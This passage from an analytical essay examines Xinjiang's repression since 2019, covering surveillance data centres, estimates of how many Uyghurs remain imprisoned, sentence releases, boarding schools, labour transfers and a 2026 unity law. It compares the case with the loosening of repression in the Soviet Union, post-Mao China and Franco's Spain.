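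Thum told Radio Free Asia (*China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention*, 2025) that the finding about checkpoints did not cover surveillance people can't immediately see. Police can remove a checkpoint because they trust people more or because cameras and phone records now serve the same purpose, and someone walking down the street would find it hard to tell which.

In a study of Xinjiang's data centres, C4ADS (2026) examined government documents from 2024 and 2025. The documents describe the digitisation of medical, educational, judicial and administrative systems, with alerts that signs of a person's ethnicity can trigger.

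One contract, from 2024, is for a system to monitor students at the Yanqi Vocational Technical School, which the Production and Construction Corps runs. The system tracks students' movements, their meals and whether they are back by curfew. The contract specifies American processors and graphics cards that are too weak to fall under American export controls on AI hardware, so the limits on advanced chips that Anthropic recommends would not have stopped this purchase.

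C4ADS also found that the regional branch of the state company China Telecom operates at least four data centres and has contracts with the Corps. Data centres serve hospitals and shops as well as police, but the authorities were investing in storing and processing personal data years after the camps had closed. Alison Killing, an architect who reported on Xinjiang for the Financial Times, also says surveillance has grown, according to WBUR's *How China is breaking apart Uyghurs and their culture* (2026).

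### How many people are still in prison

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people remain in prison. Researchers estimate the number from how many people prosecutors charged, how many of those went to prison, and how long their sentences were.

In February 2022, Xinjiang's regional procuratorate reported 540,826 prosecutions since 2017. Another 37,819 in 2022 brought the total to 578,645. Chinese courts convict more than 99.9 per cent of defendants, so nearly all of these people must have been convicted.

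Available data do not show whether judges went back to shorter sentences once the campaign slowed, because the courts stopped publishing a breakdown of sentence lengths after 2017. Before 2017, about 11 per cent of sentences in Xinjiang were for more than five years. In 2017 the share was 87 per cent. A leaked list from Konasheher County gives an average of 9.24 years for 2017, and larger collections of cases from across the region average 8.5 to 8.8 years.

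Thum estimated in 2025, using the prosecution totals and samples of sentences, that 459,234 people prosecuted between 2017 and 2022 were still in prison on sentences of five years or more. That is 79 per cent of everyone prosecuted in those years. The estimate could be too high if many of the later sentences were short, or if prisons had released people on time. It could also undercount all prisoners, because it leaves out those sentenced before 2017 or after 2022, and the official figures may omit cases handled by the Corps.

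In *UHRP Analysis Finds 1 in 26 Uyghurs Imprisoned*, Carrdus and Irwin (2024) take 578,500, almost the full number of prosecutions, as the prison population. They accept that some prisoners must have finished their terms but assume that new ones replaced them, which the numbers don't support. About 106,000 Uyghurs from southern Xinjiang alone were due for release in 2024, according to a schedule in Xinjiang Victims Database's *Life after prison?* (2026), while prosecutors charged fewer than 38,000 people in the whole region in 2022, the last year with a published figure.

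The database built its release schedule from the sentences of 13,537 documented prisoners. It estimated that 5 per cent of the 9.2 million Uyghurs in the south, or 460,000 people, had gone to prison, and it treated them all as if police had detained them in 2017. This figure is close to Thum's 459,234 only by coincidence, because the database estimated how many people from the south had ever entered prison in this period, while Thum estimated how many people in all of Xinjiang were still there in 2025. By the database's schedule, about 171,000 people would still be in prison after the releases due in 2026, and 119,000 after those due in 2027.

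The same schedule can be applied to the official prosecutions, year by year. In the database's sample, 82 per cent of prisoners are still inside after five years, 43 per cent after seven and 37 per cent after nine. If everyone prosecuted had received terms like these and left on time, the numbers would be roughly as follows:

| Year of prosecution | People prosecuted | Still in prison at the end of 2024 | Still in prison at the end of 2026 |
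|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 215,823 | 92,000 | 80,000 |
| 2018 | 135,546 | 89,000 | 54,000 |
| 2019 | 96,596 | 79,000 | 41,000 |
| 2020 | 48,258 | 47,000 | 32,000 |
| 2021 | 44,603 | 44,000 | 37,000 |
| 2022 | 37,819 | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| Total | 578,645 | 388,000 | about 280,000 |

The 2024 total is about 15 per cent below Thum's estimate, a small gap given how little anyone knows about the sentences. The 2026 total is much lower than the half a million that many news reports still give, and it would fall below 200,000 if courts had returned to ordinary sentences by 2020. Including people sentenced before 2017 or after 2022 would raise the number, although many of the later group are probably ordinary criminals. "Hundreds of thousands", the phrase Human Rights Watch used in August 2026, is therefore safer than half a million, unless officials have been extending sentences on a large scale.

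Detention capacity can't settle whether repression eased. A May 2026 Financial Times analysis, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that Xinjiang appears to have more prison capacity per person than anywhere else in the world. Ruser thinks the region probably has room for more than half a million prisoners. The Xinjiang Victims Database measured the cells of the region's pre-trial detention centres from satellite images and found that their capacity had grown fivefold in ten years, to around 100,000. One of the newest centres, in Tumshuq, dates from 2022 or 2023.

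Detention capacity understated the number of inmates in 2017, when cells were badly overcrowded, and may now overstate it. At the detention centre in Dabancheng in 2021, reporters saw six to ten inmates in each cell, filling only half the benches, and officials said one section was closed, according to the Taipei Times. Officials had arranged the visit, but overcrowding was probably rarer everywhere by then because police were arresting fewer people.

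### What happens when a sentence ends

Many five-year prison terms began to expire in 2022. Whether prisons release these people on time is a useful sign of whether the authorities still consider them dangerous, since the state could easily find reasons to keep them.

At the height of the campaign, the authorities sometimes kept people in detention after their prison sentences ended. When Rustem Dadihan finished his sentence in Urumqi on 28 February 2019, police took him directly from the detention centre to a camp. The Xinjiang Victims Database lists 50 people who went from prison to camp in this way. Courts also lengthened sentences. In 2018 Ismayil Sidiq, a farmer serving ten years, received another eleven for praying in secret, scolding fellow prisoners for informing on him and refusing to write a "thought report".

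The more recent cases are mostly better. In March 2025 a government website in Kashgar published a list of 20 people who had completed a one-month course for couriers. Eight of them were on the database's list of prisoners and must have been free by then. Yusup Eziz's seven-year term was due to end in March 2022. Four months later he registered a motorcycle, which he eventually crashed, and in November 2025 he placed a notice about it in the Aksu Daily. Two people who had received three-year sentences after the protests of November 2022 have also gone home.

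These cases came to light largely by chance, and some families abroad keep quiet about a release because they fear that publicity could undo it. The database has more reports of releases on time than of extended terms, but too few of either to establish which is normal. It also lists 177 people who died while serving sentences after 2017. Six students who worked with the Uyghur scholar Ilham Tohti are unaccounted for, although the last of their sentences ended in early 2022.

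The authorities now seem to treat at least some sentences as finite, which they did not do in 2019. But they have announced no amnesty, even for people like Ezizgul Memet, who received a ten-year sentence in 2017 for studying the Quran with her mother for three days in 1976, when she was about six. Such prisoners would have been among the easiest to release if the authorities were holding them only because they feared violence.

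### Schools, work and the law of 2026

While prosecutions fell, the state took more children out of Uyghur-speaking homes. In Guma County, 27,569 pupils boarded in 2024, including 12,070 in primary school. Grose calculates that about 28 per cent of primary pupils and more than 60 per cent of lower secondary pupils board in Niya County, where over 90 per cent of residents are Uyghur. Thum found that officials aim to enrol all of the region's middle-school pupils in boarding schools.

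Many rural children elsewhere in China also board, because local governments have merged village schools. Boarding in Xinjiang is formally voluntary, but families often have no other school nearby, and subsidies make boarding cheap. The biggest difference in Xinjiang is language. Most schools there now seem to teach mainly or only in Chinese, and boarding keeps Uyghur children from speaking Uyghur at home in the evening. A separate programme sends lower secondary pupils to schools in cities across the region, and most of these schools let them go home only once a year.

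Under labour transfers, officials find rural adults jobs in factories or on farms away from home. Radio Free Asia reports Thum's finding that close to three million people were in forced labour placements in 2023. That number is probably too high. Grose explains that the official statistic behind such figures counts each time somebody leaves to work, so a person who takes two jobs in a year is counted twice. In 2019 the government put the region's entire surplus rural workforce at 2.59 million, fewer than the number of people supposedly transferred.

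Some of the transfers also exist only on paper. Shao Xiangli, an official posted to a village near Atush, wrote in a published diary in 2018 that at least seven or eight villagers came in one day to say they would not go. Two months later, Shao and the village party secretary went through 454 names to decide whom they could record as transferred, and were still far short of their quota. The diary is good evidence that the programme was unpopular and that officials pushed people into it. It also suggests that local totals are unreliable.

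The labour transfers were meant to do more than raise incomes. In 2020 officials in one village near Kashgar sent workers under 30 outside Xinjiang, partly to help them break free from "old habits and mindsets". Researchers at a Chinese university had already recommended such transfers as a way to reduce the density of the Uyghur population. Meanwhile, one county in Yunnan sent 1,000 workers to Xinjiang in spring 2023 and 653 more in 2025.

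The Ethnic Unity and Progress Promotion Law of 2026 gives this approach a permanent basis. Human Rights Watch says the law formalises existing policies to erase minority rights, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, expressed concern about it in June. The Chinese government adopted the law more than nine years after the last attack it has reported, and the law applies to every minority in the country, including peoples with no recent history of violence. Its timing and scope suggest that the government was not responding only to terrorism in Xinjiang.

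### Fear, control or assimilation

The view that control rises and falls with perceived threats (hypothesis B) fits the timing of detention. Officials planned an emergency of about five years, and the attacks stopped. The camps then closed and prosecutions fell, although the national leader had not changed. The party had enough cells to keep detaining people if it had valued detention for its own sake.

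Hypothesis B explains the treatment of children less well. Boarding schools for seven-year-olds are hard to explain as a response to bombings unless leaders regard Uyghur identity itself as the danger. Many of them may, since they have described religious ideas as a virus. But in that case "threat" means little more than being different, and the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from the view that the policy's aim is assimilation.

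Forced assimilation (hypothesis C) best explains what grew after 2019: teaching in Chinese, work far from home and a national law on unity. It can also explain why the camps closed, because schools assimilate people too, more slowly but with less attention. Grose reads the whole record as forced assimilation. The hypothesis explains less well why the state keeps so many elderly and middle-aged people in prison at great expense, though removing those who pass on religion to the young would also serve assimilation.

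Hypothesis A, that the party wants control as an end in itself, fits the continued investment in data and the lack of an amnesty, but it fits the drop in prosecutions poorly. The decline in checkpoints is ambiguous, because better surveillance would let the police remove them without giving up any control.

Foreign pressure may also have mattered. The camps closed in 2019, as criticism abroad was growing, and a prison sentence is easier to defend in public than detention without trial. But according to ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* (2026), the foreign response has since lost most of its momentum, and there is no sign that Beijing has reopened the camps, perhaps because it no longer needs them. On balance, the party-state's fear seems to explain how many people it locked up, and its aim of assimilation seems to explain how it treated the rest.

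### When other dictatorships loosened

The Soviet Union is evidence against the idea that dictators become less repressive when they are secure. By 1950 Stalin had defeated Germany, acquired the atomic bomb and eliminated every rival, yet the labour camps were at their fullest, with about 2.5 million prisoners. Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Three weeks later, though the country was no safer than before his death, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million people, mostly ordinary criminals. Over the next few years they released most of the political prisoners.

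China followed a similar course after Mao Zedong's death in September 1976. Within four years the party had cleared about half a million people it had condemned as "rightists" in the 1950s, and mosques in Xinjiang began to reopen. This happened while China still had a hostile Soviet army on its northern border and fought a war with Vietnam in 1979. But the new leaders did not tolerate challenges to their rule, as the shootings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 showed.

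In both the Soviet Union and China, a change of leader explains the loosening better than greater security does. The successors also had a personal motive to ease repression, because Stalin and Mao had terrorised the party elite along with everyone else. Deng Xiaoping, Mao's eventual successor, had been purged twice. Xi's successors would have less personal motive to help Uyghurs, few of whom have any influence in Beijing. A new leader also does not guarantee a loosening, since power in North Korea has passed from father to son twice without a comparable release of prisoners.

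Spain under Francisco Franco is closer to what has happened in Xinjiang. After winning the civil war in 1939, Franco held about 270,000 prisoners. By 1945 the number was well under 100,000, although his rule was secure and lasted another thirty years. He had several motives for letting most of the prisoners go, since the enemy was beaten, the prisons were expensive and his allies in the world war were losing. But for decades afterwards the regime kept the Catalan and Basque languages out of state schools.
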